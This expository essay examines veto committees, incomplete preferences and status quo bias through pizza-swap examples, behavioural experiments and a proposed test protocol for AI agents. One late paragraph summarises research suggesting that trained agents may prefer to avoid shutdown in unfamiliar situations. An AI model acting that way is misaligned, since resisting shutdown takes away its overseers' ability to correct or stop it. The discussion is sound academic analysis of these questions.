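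Ortoleva (2008) starts from an agent's preferences under each possible status quo and derives a similar rule, in which the agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution in a set. In this framework, having a status quo makes the agent more averse to uncertainty than it would be without one.

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, extended the idea to choices of any kind, and later gave a simpler version in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013). For a finite set of options, the model makes three assumptions about behaviour:

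- As long as the holding stays the same, choices from different menus are consistent with one another in the way a utility maximizer's would be.
- If the agent gives up x for y, it would choose y over x with neither in hand. And an option that it chooses from a menu while holding something else is the only one it chooses from that menu once it holds that option.
- A holding that the agent is ready to leave for any other option on the menu has no effect on which of them it takes.

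The last assumption is the most doubtful. Someone who will become homeless unless she takes a job in Boston or San Diego probably compares the two jobs as if she had no status quo. But if she has a job in New York that she would leave for either, living in New York may still make her favour Boston.

Masatlioglu and Ok proved that choices satisfy these assumptions exactly when there are criteria u₁, …, uₖ that produce them by the following rule. With nothing in hand, the agent chooses the option with the highest total, u₁ + … + uₖ. When it holds x, it discards every option that scores lower than x on any criterion, then chooses the one with the highest total among those that remain. No two options have the same score on every criterion, so each remaining option other than x is better than x on at least one criterion and worse on none.

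That first step is the veto rule, with criteria in place of members. But Masatlioglu and Ok's agent also has a complete ranking, which it uses when the veto rule gives no answer, either because it holds nothing or because several changes pass. It would therefore look like a utility maximizer in a questionnaire, where it holds nothing, and like a veto committee in a market, where it starts with something. The ranking can combine the criteria through any function that rises with each of them, not only a sum, so the theorem doesn't give the agent fixed exchange rates between its criteria.

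*Efficient and Non-Deteriorating Choice* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2002) asks when a record of choices could come from a committee of n members that never picks an option any member considers worse than the status quo, and never picks an option when every member prefers another on the menu. Suppose the menu has a plain pizza, a small pepperoni and a large pepperoni. An agent takes the large pepperoni when it holds the small one, but takes the small pepperoni when it holds the plain pizza. No such committee could make both choices. The first shows that every member prefers the large pepperoni to the small, so the second passes over an option that every member prefers.

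Bossert and Sprumont's general condition extends this to chains. If a series of accepted moves leads from y to x, the agent must never choose y from a menu that contains x. Every committee satisfies this condition. If the set of options is finite, every record of choices that satisfies it also fits a committee of some size.

### Habit, ignorance, noise and history

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) documented the tendency to keep what one has, both in experiments and in real decisions about health plans and pensions. Economists have called this tendency *status quo bias* ever since. Vetoes are only one possible cause of this bias.

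The simplest alternative explanation is habit. An agent that is indifferent between two pizzas may keep the one it has because it has no reason to switch. The sweetening test rules this out if the agent still refuses to switch when the other pizza is made slightly better.

Random error makes an agent look undecided but not especially inclined to keep what it has. A maximizer that values two pizzas about equally and makes mistakes will accept a swap about half the time in each direction, whereas a committee should refuse nearly every time. The rate of swapping also helps to identify another kind of agent with many members, which follows the *random-member rule*: one member, drawn by chance, makes each choice alone. If the two pizza lovers are equally likely to be drawn, the agent will swap a small pepperoni for a large mushroom about half the time.

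Ignorance is harder to exclude. An agent often knows more about what it holds than about what it is offered, and it may suspect that someone trying to trade away a mushroom pizza knows of something wrong with it. *Cognition in Seemingly Riskless Choices and Judgments* explains status quo bias similarly, using preferences that vary randomly and expectations that people revise as they learn. Someone who has only eaten pepperoni pizza may even regard a larger pepperoni pizza as safe and a mushroom pizza as a gamble. Letting the agent try every pizza before it receives one should weaken refusals caused by ignorance, but not those of a committee whose members know what they want.

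A single utility function could also count history, so that "mushroom after giving up pepperoni" is worth less than "mushroom from the start". Without further limits, such a function fits any behaviour. It becomes testable if it implies that how the agent got its pizza affects its later choices. A tester can give two copies of an agent the same small mushroom pizza, one directly and one through an earlier swap, and then make them the same offers. The veto rule predicts the same answers from both, because it depends only on the current holding. If the only effect of history is a penalty for having just changed pizzas, the agent has a utility function with a switching cost.

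### Four offers that a switching cost can't explain

Switching takes effort, and an agent may refuse a better option because it isn't better by enough. To model this, let u be the agent's utility function and let k(x) be the cost of giving up x. The agent swaps x for y when

u(y) > u(x) + k(x).

The cost may be the same for every holding, or some holdings may be harder to leave than others.

An agent with one utility function and a complete ranking can still pass the usual sweetening test for incomplete preferences if swapping lowers its utility. Suppose it values a small pepperoni pizza at 1, a small mushroom at 1.5 and a large pepperoni at 2, and each swap lowers its utility by 0.75. The agent will swap the small pepperoni for the large one, but it won't swap the small pepperoni for the mushroom, or the mushroom for either pepperoni. To an observer, the mushroom looks unranked against both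 sizes of pepperoni.

Wentworth's original menu doesn't reveal a committee either. An agent that values a plain pizza at 0, a pizza with one topping at 1 and a pizza with both toppings at 2, and has a switching cost of 0.5, answers every offer exactly as the committee does.

The test needs two improvements that have nothing to do with each other, which the four pizzas provide. The committee answers the key offers like this:

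| Pizza held | Offered a large pepperoni | Offered a large mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Small pepperoni | accepts | refuses |
| Small mushroom | refuses | accepts |

No agent with one utility function and costs of the kind above can give these four answers. One of the large pizzas must have at least as much utility as the other. Suppose it is the large pepperoni. The agent would trade its small mushroom for a large mushroom, so the large mushroom is worth the cost of leaving. The large pepperoni is worth at least as much and the cost of leaving is the same, so the agent should accept that too, but it refuses. If the large mushroom has more utility, the same argument applies to the agent that holds a small pepperoni.

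In symbols, write p and P for the small and large pepperoni, and m and M for the small and large mushroom. The four answers, taken in the order accept, refuse, accept, refuse, give

u(P) > u(p) + k(p) ≥ u(M) > u(m) + k(m) ≥ u(P),

so u(P) would have to be greater than itself. Adding a cost of taking up each new pizza, whatever the agent held before, doesn't rescue the explanation. We can subtract that cost from the new pizza's utility and repeat the argument.

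#### Thresholds and intervals

R. Duncan Luce introduced *semiorders* in 1956 to describe people who can't taste the difference between cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar. In 1958 Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed that, for a finite set of options, semiorders are exactly the rankings that come from a utility function with a constant threshold, such as a constant switching cost. The agent prefers y to x only if u(y) exceeds u(x) by more than that threshold.

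*Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals* (Fishburn, 1970) lets the threshold differ between options. We can picture each pizza x as an interval from u(x) to u(x) + k(x). The agent swaps x for y if y's interval lies entirely above x's. Such rankings are called *interval orders*.

Fishburn and Trotter (1999) describe interval orders and semiorders by the patterns they can't contain. An interval order has no "2 + 2", which is two pairs of options where each pair has a better and a worse member, but no option in one pair is ranked against any option in the other. The four pizzas form a 2 + 2. A semiorder also has no "1 + 3", which is three options ranked in a chain and a fourth that isn't ranked against any of them.

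The second pattern is a separate test for constant costs. Suppose an agent swaps a small pepperoni for a large one and a large one for an extra-large, but won't swap the small pepperoni for a mushroom or the mushroom for the extra-large pepperoni. If every swap has a constant cost k, the two accepted swaps imply that the agent values the extra-large more than 2k above the small. The two refusals imply that the difference is at most 2k, so no constant cost fits. An agent that found mushroom pizzas unusually hard to part with could still give these answers, so this pattern rules out fewer explanations than the four-pizza pattern does.

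The converse of the result about interval orders holds for finite menus. If the accepted swaps are transitive and contain no 2 + 2, some utility function with costs that depend on the holding reproduces all of them. A tester who doesn't know an agent's drives can therefore offer it every swap on a long menu and look for a 2 + 2 in the answers. If none appears, the tester need not suppose that the agent has more than one drive.

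#### Allowing for mistakes

Real agents don't answer the same way every time, but the argument still works with swap rates. Suppose that the chance of a swap never falls as the new pizza's utility rises, and otherwise depends only on what the agent holds. Then agents that hold a small pepperoni should accept the large pizza with the higher utility at least as often as the other large pizza, and so should agents that hold a small mushroom. With a committee, each group instead accepts the large pizza more often when it has the same topping as the small one they hold. An agent that follows the random-member rule can show the same pattern, so the tester also has to check that swaps to a different topping are rare, not just less common.

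### Costs that depend on the pair

The proof fails if the cost of a swap depends on both the pizza given up and the pizza taken. Guney and Richter (2018) study agents with such costs in *Costly switching from a status quo*. If small pizzas are worth 1 and large ones 2, and a swap costs 0.5 within a topping and 1.5 between toppings, the agent will trade a small pizza for a large one with the same topping and refuse every other swap, as the committee does.

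Switching often takes effort in everyday life. Upgrading to a newer phone from the same company is easy, while moving to another company's phone means transferring files and learning new habits. Similarly, a software agent might need little work to upgrade a tool but much more to replace it with a different one.

Masatlioglu and Ok's agent already has this form. It maximizes one function, with no penalty for changes that no criterion rules out and a prohibitive penalty for the rest. If the tester allows a separate penalty for every pair of options, no list of choices can distinguish a committee from a single utility function.

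The two explanations still differ in how much they predict. Four pizzas allow twelve swaps, and adding an extra-large pizza of each topping raises this to thirty. The hypothesis of a pepperoni lover and a mushroom lover already implies an answer to each of the eighteen new offers, while an unrestricted cost model needs eighteen new costs and could have fitted any answers without a cycle. Longer menus also test claims about the number of members more strictly. Bossert and Sprumont showed that any record that meets their condition fits a two-member committee if there are at most five options, but may not if there are six or more.

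#### Loss aversion

Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, is an important case of a swapping penalty that depends on the pair of options. In the standard model, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1991, the agent compares each option with what it already holds, one quality at a time. Suppose a small pizza has one unit of its topping and a large pizza has two, and each unit counts as 1 when gained and 2.5 when lost. Swapping a small pepperoni for a large mushroom gains 2 and loses 2.5, so the agent refuses. It refuses to swap a small mushroom for a large pepperoni for the same reason. It accepts a larger pizza with the same topping in both cases, so all four of its answers match the committee's.

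A larger sweetener separates the loss-averse agent from the two pizza lovers. The agent would give up a small pepperoni for three units of mushroom, but the pepperoni lover would never accept that trade. However, a different committee behaves exactly like the loss-averse agent, except in ties. One member values pepperoni 2.5 times as much as mushroom, and the other values mushroom 2.5 times as much as pepperoni. The first member is harder to satisfy when the agent would lose pepperoni, and demands 2.5 units of mushroom for each unit lost. The second likewise demands 2.5 units of pepperoni for each unit of mushroom lost.

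So when every unit counts equally, loss aversion and a veto committee describe the same behaviour. Mandler prefers the committee description because it doesn't require assuming that losses hurt more than gains please. The agent judges each change by the most pessimistic of its candidate preferences.

The descriptions stop implying the same behaviour when each extra unit counts for less than the one before, as Tversky and Kahneman assumed. In an example from Masatlioglu and Ok, gaining a mug counts as 1, losing it counts as −2, and gaining d dollars counts as d to the power 0.8. An agent that starts with nothing chooses the mug and $100 over $103 alone, by 40.81 to 40.76. Once it holds the mug and the $100, it compares every option with them. Gaining another $3 now counts as 2.41, which outweighs losing the mug, so the agent immediately swaps for the $103 it just rejected.

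A committee can't do this if it never picks an option when all its members prefer another on the menu. Masatlioglu and Ok show that only the version of loss aversion in which every unit counts equally is always consistent with status quo bias. This is also the version that a committee can reproduce.

### A protocol for an AI agent

These results suggest how to test an AI agent. Suppose a tester suspects that an agent that writes software has separate drives for fast code and for readable code. The tester prepares four versions of a program: one fairly fast, one very fast, one fairly readable and one very readable. The two fast versions are equally hard to read, and the two readable ones are equally slow.

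The tester should first give the agent one of the two weaker versions, chosen at random, as the code it will keep working with, because a holding that is only mentioned in the question may not affect the agent at all. Each trial should start in a fresh session so that earlier offers can't influence the answer. The tester should tell the agent that swapping takes no work and that no more offers will follow. The agent should also be able to inspect and run all four versions beforehand.

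The tester then makes one offer at a time. The offers must include both the very fast and the very readable version from each starting point, because the test compares those four acceptance rates. If the agent turns down a faster version of its fast program, the improvement may be too small to matter to it, and its other refusals mean little until the tester finds a faster version that it accepts.

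A test needs to reverse the agent's holdings as well as the direction of the trade, because some agents with complete preferences refuse small trades both ways from a single starting point. For instance, an agent that judges a program by the weaker of its two qualities won't move away from a balanced version in either direction, but from an unbalanced version it will readily give up some of the stronger quality for more of the weaker one. A committee with a range of exchange rates resists small trades in both directions from every starting point.

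Next, the tester can keep improving the readable version until the agent gives up its fast one, then start the agent with the readable version and keep improving the fast one. If the agent eventually switches in both directions, the two switching points mark the edges of the gap. If it never switches, the committee's members may care about only one quality each. As a check, the tester should also offer a version that is more readable and just as fast, which no member has reason to block. An agent that turns this down is probably refusing changes in general.

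The wording needs as much care as the offers. As Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out, the order and labels of the options shouldn't affect a rational choice. A language model that tends to say "no", or to pick the first option, would seem attached to what it has if that answer always meant keeping it. The tester should therefore vary the order, and sometimes ask "Will you give up your version?" and sometimes "Will you keep your version?". In other trials, the new version should replace the old one unless the agent objects. Doing nothing usually means keeping the current version, so these trials separate the two to show whether the agent protects what it has or what it gets by default.

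The tester can also ask the agent to choose between versions before it holds one. Under Masatlioglu and Ok's assumptions, an agent that gives up x for y should also choose y over x when it holds neither, and should keep the version it chose once it holds it. If the agent often breaks these rules, its refusals probably come from something other than a stable set of criteria.

A negative result is ambiguous. If the agent swaps its fairly fast program for the very readable one, and its fairly readable program for the very fast one, it may always have had a single utility function. But two drives that had agreed to accept any large improvement would behave the same way, as the pizza lovers do when a coin decides their first pizza.

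A last variation recreates the committee's missed gain. The tester gives the agent the fairly fast version and tells it in advance that it will be offered the fairly readable version and then, if it accepts, the very fast one. A veto committee refuses the first offer, whereas an agent that compares whole plans accepts it because the second offer depends on it.

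## What have tests on people found?

People often keep what they have when offered an alternative of similar value, and some also act as if they had preferential gaps. Both findings fit a veto committee, but they come mostly from different experiments. Studies of the status quo give people something to keep but seldom improve the alternative enough to rule out indifference. Studies of preferential gaps do vary the alternative's quality, but participants start with nothing, so there is no status quo for a veto to preserve.

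### Keeping the option already in place

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave 486 students an unpaid questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. In one question, students chose where to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, the student had inherited money. In the other versions, much of the inheritance was already in one of the investments, and the student could leave it there or move it at negligible cost. No student saw two versions of the same question.

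Most options were more popular as the status quo. When students chose between four car colours, 22 percent picked red under the neutral wording, 53 percent when red was the status quo, and 15 percent when another colour was. The pooled results fit a simple rule. If a share n of students choose an option under the neutral wording, then about

- 0.17 + 0.83n choose it when it is the status quo
- 0.83n choose it when another option is the status quo.

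We would see the same figures if 17 percent of students kept whatever the question gave them and the rest ignored the status quo, or if every student were slightly reluctant to change. The design can't separate these explanations because each student answered only one version of the question. A committee with a gap in its preferences should keep its option nearly every time, so the effect is smaller than we would expect if all the students were such committees. But the students only read in a questionnaire that they held an option, which is a weak form of holding one.

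Answers to another question look more like a gap in preferences. One group imagined a firm in an old building and stated how much extra rent they would pay to move to a better one. A second group imagined the firm in the better building and stated the rent cut they would need to move to the old one. On a common scale, the first group valued the difference at 10.1 percent of the rent and the second at 22.4 percent. An agent with a range of valuations would give two such answers, although here they came from different people.

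Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans. They found the bias in decisions about road-safety budgets, investments and college jobs, but little sign of it for car colours. They suggest that people imagine drawbacks and uncertainties in changing jobs, even though the question doesn't mention them, whereas changing the colour of a car on order only requires telling the dealer. This counts somewhat against vetoes, since the bias faded in the question that left the least room for other explanations. But a choice of colour may also cause little conflict between a person's drives. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, had a chatbot put the other three questions to 756 people. After a simple opening task, the results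 matched the earlier studies on two of the three.

In a 1989 test with real objects, Jack Knetsch gave each student in one group a coffee mug and later offered to swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. A second group received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. About nine in ten people in each group kept what they had, while a third group, who were given neither and chose between them, split fairly evenly. If the groups were alike, at least four in five people would have kept whichever object they were given, because only about one in ten would have given up the mug and one in ten the chocolate. The same calculation for the questionnaire gives a minimum of only 17 percent.

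The veto rule's first prediction is that people will refuse to swap in either direction. Knetsch observed such refusals, but he offered an even exchange, so indifference would explain them equally well. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, cite work by John List showing that professional traders are less prone to status quo bias. Habit or unfamiliarity would explain this more easily than a fixed veto would, but traders may also value a mug only for the price it will fetch, which puts every object on one scale.

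### Prudence or loss aversion?

The best-known explanation is loss aversion, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) set out in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*. Whether people own the mug or the chocolate, losing it matters more to them than gaining the other.

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this approach lets preferences change with what a person owns, as if the mug owner and the chocolate owner were different people. That makes it impossible to say whether a swap made the person better off, and hard to test claims about what they prefer. Mandler proposes that preferences stay the same but are incomplete, and that keeping the status quo is a sensible way to act on them.

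Someone who swaps whenever they lack a preference can lose money in Chang's money pump, for example by trading a mug and a dollar for the chocolate, and then the chocolate for the mug alone. A person who gives up what they have only for something they prefer can't lose the dollar this way. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, adds that people with conflicting attitudes may require all of them to agree before leaving the status quo, which is almost exactly the rule of a veto committee.

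The argument shows that keeping the status quo is a safe policy, but not the only one. Thornley's policy would also save the dollar, and it would still let the person swap the mug for the chocolate. Mandler also infers that the habit has no reason to disappear, since it serves people's interests, but List's traders suggest that it sometimes disappears.

*A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, by Gal, also explains the bias without loss aversion. Gal starts from the idea that people act only when they have a motive to, and that their preferences are often fuzzy. A mug owner who doesn't clearly prefer the chocolate has no motive to swap. In a veto committee, by contrast, one drive wants the chocolate and another opposes the swap. Both descriptions predict that the person keeps the mug.

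Choices between mugs and chocolate can't easily distinguish a veto committee from loss aversion, since a simple form of loss aversion predicts the same swaps. Maltz and Romagnoli looked for a case where the two predictions differ. They gave 143 students a gamble that paid $10 or $4, depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. The students had compared this gamble with 15 others before owning it, and now decided whether to swap it for each of them. Some bags held 50 chips of each colour, while others held an unknown mixture.

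Loss aversion predicts a status quo bias whether or not the mixtures are known, but Bewley's model, in which committee members hold different probabilities, predicts it only when at least one mixture is unknown.

| Bag for the gamble owned | Bag for the alternative | Loss aversion predicts | Bewley's model predicts | Effect of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | bias | no bias | not significant |
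| Known | Unknown | bias | bias | 12 points |
| Unknown | Known | bias | bias | 10 points |
| Unknown | Unknown | bias | bias | not significant |

The last column shows how much owning the gamble raised the chance of choosing it. Bewley's model correctly predicts three of the cases and loss aversion two, but neither predicts the whole pattern. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that the bias depends on how different the two options are. That might fit a committee whose members care about different qualities, but their experiment varied only what people knew about the odds.

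### Experiments built to find gaps

We can infer preferences directly from choices only if we assume the preferences are complete (Danan 2005, *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*). Experimenters who want to test completeness therefore offer people some way to avoid choosing.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a guaranteed sum to a later session, at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent should take either option now and save the cost. Enough people postponed that Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded preferences were "significantly incomplete". In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) object that this conclusion needs a further assumption linking incomplete preferences to a wish for flexibility. A person with complete preferences might also pay to wait, for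 example if they expected their tastes to change.

Cettolin and Riedl gave participants a different way to avoid choosing: they could declare indifference and let a fair random device choose for them. Participants made 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the right colour. The first urn gave a known chance of winning, which fell from 100 percent to zero in steps of five points. The second always held the same unknown mixture.

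This design repeats the sweetening test, because each step makes the known urn slightly better or worse. Someone who gives the unknown urn a single value can be indifferent at one step at most. Cettolin and Riedl therefore took two or more uses of the random device as evidence of a gap, and ran two further experiments for comparison:

| Choice | People analysed | Used the random device at least twice |
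|---|---|---|
| Known urn or unknown urn, both with a €15 prize | 35 | 48% |
| Known urn with a €15 prize or a sure €7.50 | 40 | 10% |
| Known urn with a €15 prize or unknown urn with a €20 prize | 38 | about 60% |

The samples are small, partly because Cettolin and Riedl left out everyone who made an obviously inferior choice at either end of the list. This removed 20 of 55 people in the first experiment, though the full sample gave similar results. Most people who used the device repeatedly did so at neighbouring steps, as expected if their preferences had a gap. Raising the prize on the unknown urn also had the predicted effect of shifting these choices to steps where the known urn gave a higher chance of winning. Insensitivity to small changes in probability could explain the choices of only 3 of the 17 repeat users in the first experiment. The later journal version, *Revealed preferences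 under uncertainty* (2019), also reports a share of about half, but it counts people whose choices fit a generalization of Bewley's model.

The second row of the table limits what we can conclude about drives. If people had one drive for safety and another for winnings, each with a veto, many should have had trouble comparing a gamble to a sure €7.50. Only one in ten did, which suggests that most of the gaps in people's preferences came from not knowing the odds. Danan and Ziegelmeyer did find incompleteness in choices between lotteries and sure sums, so the result seems to depend on whether the test lets people postpone a choice or hand it to a random device.

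A random device may also appeal to people for its own sake. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva told people that they would be asked the same question several times in a row, and a large majority still changed their answers at least once. Forgetting can't explain this, so some people probably varied their answers on purpose. A person who prefers a coin toss between two gambles to either gamble alone has ranked all three options. That preference violates the independence condition of expected utility theory, but it doesn't make the person's preferences incomplete. The veto rule can't produce it either, because a coin toss between two options gives each committee member the average of their utilities for the two, which can't be higher than both. A committee might still toss a coin to choose between options it can't rank, but the toss alone doesn't prove that its preferences are incomplete.

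### Reversals and cycles in the same choices

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 investment decisions made by each of 154 people in an earlier experiment. In each round, participants divided a budget between three assets, whose prices changed from round to round. Each asset paid out in only one of three possible events. One event had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities.

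Of the 154 people, 134 (87 percent) reversed a choice at least once. They chose portfolio A in a round when they could have afforded B, and B in another round when they could have afforded A. In at least one of those rounds, the rejected portfolio would have left them with money to spare, which works like a sweetening and rules out a tie. Dembo and colleagues read these reversals as signs of incomplete preferences. Of those 134 people, 25 also had longer cycles that contained no direct reversal, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Dembo and colleagues read these as failures of transitivity.

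A pure veto model allows gaps in preferences but not cycles. If each choice expressed a preference, the model could not describe the 25 people with longer cycles without an added factor, such as mistakes.

Those cycles are weak evidence, though. Dembo and colleagues measured inconsistency by how far they had to shrink every budget before the contradictions disappeared. For the median person, a 3.6 percent cut was enough. For all but four people, the cut that removed the direct reversals also removed the longer cycles.

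The participants also had to choose in every round, and held no portfolio beforehand. The veto rule doesn't determine what a committee picks when it must choose without already holding something, so its choices can form a cycle even though its preferences don't. The rule forbids only a cycle of accepted swaps, and the participants were never offered a swap.

Careless choices also produce reversals, which weakens the evidence for gaps in preferences. Dembo and colleagues compared the results with those of 168 people who knew that all three events were equally likely. The median number of reversals was four in both groups. If the reversals came mainly from gaps about unknown odds, as the urn experiments might suggest, the second group should have made fewer. The reversals may instead come from errors, or from gaps unrelated to unknown odds.

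Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues required some participants to choose between real goods and let others defer the choice at a small cost. Those who could defer chose more consistently, and a model with incomplete preferences described them better than the standard model of rational choice did. Some of the inconsistency in forced choices may therefore come from making people choose between options their preferences don't rank.

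### From gaps to an internal committee

Evidence that a person considers several points of view does not by itself show that any of them has a veto. In one model that Dembo and colleagues tested, a person considers a range of probabilities for the unknown events and values each portfolio by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, so they can rank any two portfolios. This model described 43 percent of the participants better than a model with one fixed set of probabilities did, and the reverse was true for 45 percent.

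A more direct test would give people one item and offer them improved versions of both items, as in the four pizza offers. Knetsch's experiment would need a better mug and a larger bar of chocolate. People who own the plain mug should accept the better mug but refuse the larger bar, and people who own the small bar should accept the larger bar but refuse the better mug. As with the pizzas, these answers would rule out a tie or a simple switching cost, but not loss aversion.

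It would also be hard to run the whole test on one person, because owning the mug and thinking about the offers could affect how they respond when they own the chocolate. An experimenter can compare groups instead, as Knetsch did, but this shows how common each answer is, not which individuals would give all four.

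## Could training produce an agent with incomplete preferences?

Ordinary training tends to close a preferential gap wherever the gap reduces the agent's reward, but gaps may remain in situations that training never covers. Researchers have created gaps on purpose, first in simple agents and then in language models. Those agents choose at random between options they don't rank, whereas a veto committee would keep what it has.

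### How ordinary training treats a veto

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number for the results, called the reward. A training algorithm then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A reward for outcomes ranks every pair of outcomes, because it gives each outcome a number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this point to the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximizing a reward can express any goal a designer might have. A designer who relies on the hypothesis can only give agents goals that make every pair of options comparable.

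Suppose training begins with the committee of two pizza lovers, and the agent's final pizza earns 3 points per unit of pepperoni and 2 per unit of mushroom. The committee refuses all eight swaps between toppings. Four of those refusals cost it points:

| Refused swap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| small pepperoni → large mushroom | 1 |
| small mushroom → small pepperoni | 1 |
| large mushroom → large pepperoni | 2 |
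| small mushroom → large pepperoni | 4 |

The other four refusals are correct under this reward. Each of the four unranked pairs has one correct refusal and one that lowers the agent's reward. Once training has removed the refusals that lower reward, the agent ranks every pair.

Training removes some refusals much faster than others. In the simplest algorithms, the push towards accepting a swap is proportional to q(1 − q)Δ, where q is the agent's current chance of accepting and Δ is the reward it would gain. This product is 0.25Δ for an agent that accepts half the time, but only about 0.001Δ for one that accepts once in a thousand offers, because that agent rarely makes the swap and so rarely receives the reward. Training algorithms therefore usually make agents try some actions at random, but a very firm veto could outlast training if these tries were too rare.

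Neural networks also score options in a way that resembles a weighted sum more than a veto. The last layer of a typical network multiplies internal signals by learned weights and adds the results. If one signal tracks pepperoni and another tracks mushroom, enough mushroom will outweigh any loss of pepperoni. Earlier layers can compute something closer to a veto, for example by subtracting an extra penalty of K for each unit that either drive loses. It then takes 1 + K units of one topping to offset the loss of one unit of the other, so an absolute veto would need an unlimited penalty. With K = 1.5, the network behaves like the loss-averse agent described earlier, and so like a committee with a range of exchange rates.

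Developers of language models often get the reward from a second model, which they train on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that

P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's score. Suppose people compare all six pairs of our four pizzas equally often. They always choose the larger of two pizzas with the same topping, and split evenly when the toppings differ. The best-fitting scores are equal for the two large pizzas, and about 1.1 lower for both small ones. The fitted model then predicts that 75 percent of people will choose a large pizza over a small one, whatever the toppings. That is too low for pizzas with the same topping, where everyone chooses the large one, and too high for pizzas with different toppings, where only half do.

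People may also decline to choose between two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers commonly discard such pairs and treat them as lapses of rationality. In the pizza example, discarding them would leave only the comparisons within each topping. The data would not show how pepperoni compares with mushroom, but the reward model would still score both, and an agent trained on those scores would trade one for the other at a rate nobody chose.

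### Where gaps could survive

Training doesn't reward or penalise choices that never come up. Suppose every training run starts the pizza committee with a large pepperoni, which earns the most points. The committee is then right to refuse every swap, and training never teaches it to give up a mushroom pizza. If it is later given a large mushroom, it may refuse to swap it for a large pepperoni, even though the training reward favours the swap.

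In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) model an agent that learns some reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it met during training. Nothing constrains that function elsewhere. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation from which it can't get back to any familiar one, and its function makes shutting down the best action there. We can swap the values that the function gives to being shut down and to some other new state that the agent can keep revisiting. The altered function fits the training equally well, but shutting down is no longer the best action under it if the agent cares enough about the future.

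Each function in this model still ranks every pair of outcomes. The result therefore shows that training can fail to determine how an agent will compare two options, but not that the agent will leave them unranked.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that training constrains behaviour well beyond the situations it covers. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. By the same reasoning, an agent that has learned how much mushroom makes up for lost pepperoni may apply a similar rate to olives. Gaps in the agent's preferences are most likely to survive where it has met no similar trade-off.

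Incomplete preferences could also survive when the reward depends on what the agent already holds. Suppose an agent receives one offer at a time. It earns a point for any swap that the two pizza lovers would approve, loses a point for any other swap, and earns nothing for refusing. The agent that earns the most points on each offer behaves exactly like the veto committee. This reward ranks every combination of a holding and an answer, but it doesn't rank the pizzas themselves.

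Some real training may resemble this. For example, if users marked a coding assistant down whenever it rewrote working code in a different style, whichever style they started with, it would learn to keep each user's style. A language model can do this because its input includes the existing code, so its scores for keeping and changing the code can depend on which version is already there.

### Three designs that resemble vetoes

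Many AI systems have safeguards that resemble vetoes because they nearly always block certain actions, but three familiar designs of this kind still rank every pair of options.

A hard rule compares options on safety first, and considers helpfulness only if they are equally safe. An agent that follows the rule will give up a less safe option for a safer one, however much more helpful the first one was. A committee with one member for safety and another for helpfulness would refuse to swap in either direction.

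Developers can also train several reward models and judge each answer by its lowest score, so that an answer can't succeed by exploiting one model's mistakes. Suppose two reward models score the current answer at 5 and 1, and both score an alternative at 2. The lowest score rises from 1 to 2, so the agent changes its answer. A veto committee would refuse, because the first model's score falls by 3. The two rules take the minimum of different things:

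- The lowest-score rule swaps x for y if minᵢ uᵢ(y) > minᵢ uᵢ(x).
- The veto rule swaps x for y only if minᵢ [uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)] ≥ 0 and at least one member gains.

The lowest-score rule gives each option a single number, so it ranks every pair of options. The veto rule depends on how each member's score for an option differs from its score for what the agent holds now.

A weighted penalty subtracts a large multiple of the expected harm from an option's score. Wang describes how planning software in self-driving cars scores each path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best score. A very large weight on safety blocks almost every dangerous path, but a large enough gain on the other terms can still outweigh the danger.

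A model that always refuses a certain request therefore shows a preference, not a gap in its preferences. For example, a chatbot that won't replace a harmless program with malware prefers the harmless program, unless it would also refuse the reverse swap.

### Can an optimizer recognize a hard choice?

Wang argued at a 2026 conference that current AI agents can't recognize incomparable options because their designers build them as optimizers. Such agents have two basic ways to pursue several objectives. One is to combine the objectives into a weighted total, which ranks every pair of options. The other is Pareto optimization, which keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

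Pareto optimization can't distinguish between surviving options that are equally good, options that can't be compared, and options where one is far better than the other. A shopper might value two bundles of apples and oranges equally, or be unable to compare them. If one objective is to save lives and the other is to eat cake, preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake both survive, even though the first is far better.

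Wang cites a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for deciding who gets a donated liver. They identified the policies that couldn't reduce deaths, regional inequality or transport distance without doing worse on another measure. Once someone has fixed a policy's settings, it ranks all the patients automatically. The researchers left the choice between policies to the people responsible for them, so any recognition that the choice was hard had to come from outside the algorithm.

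Wang doesn't apply the argument directly to language models, which in Wang's view predict text and don't choose between real options. Developers of these models still balance accuracy against other goals during training by building those goals into a single reward.

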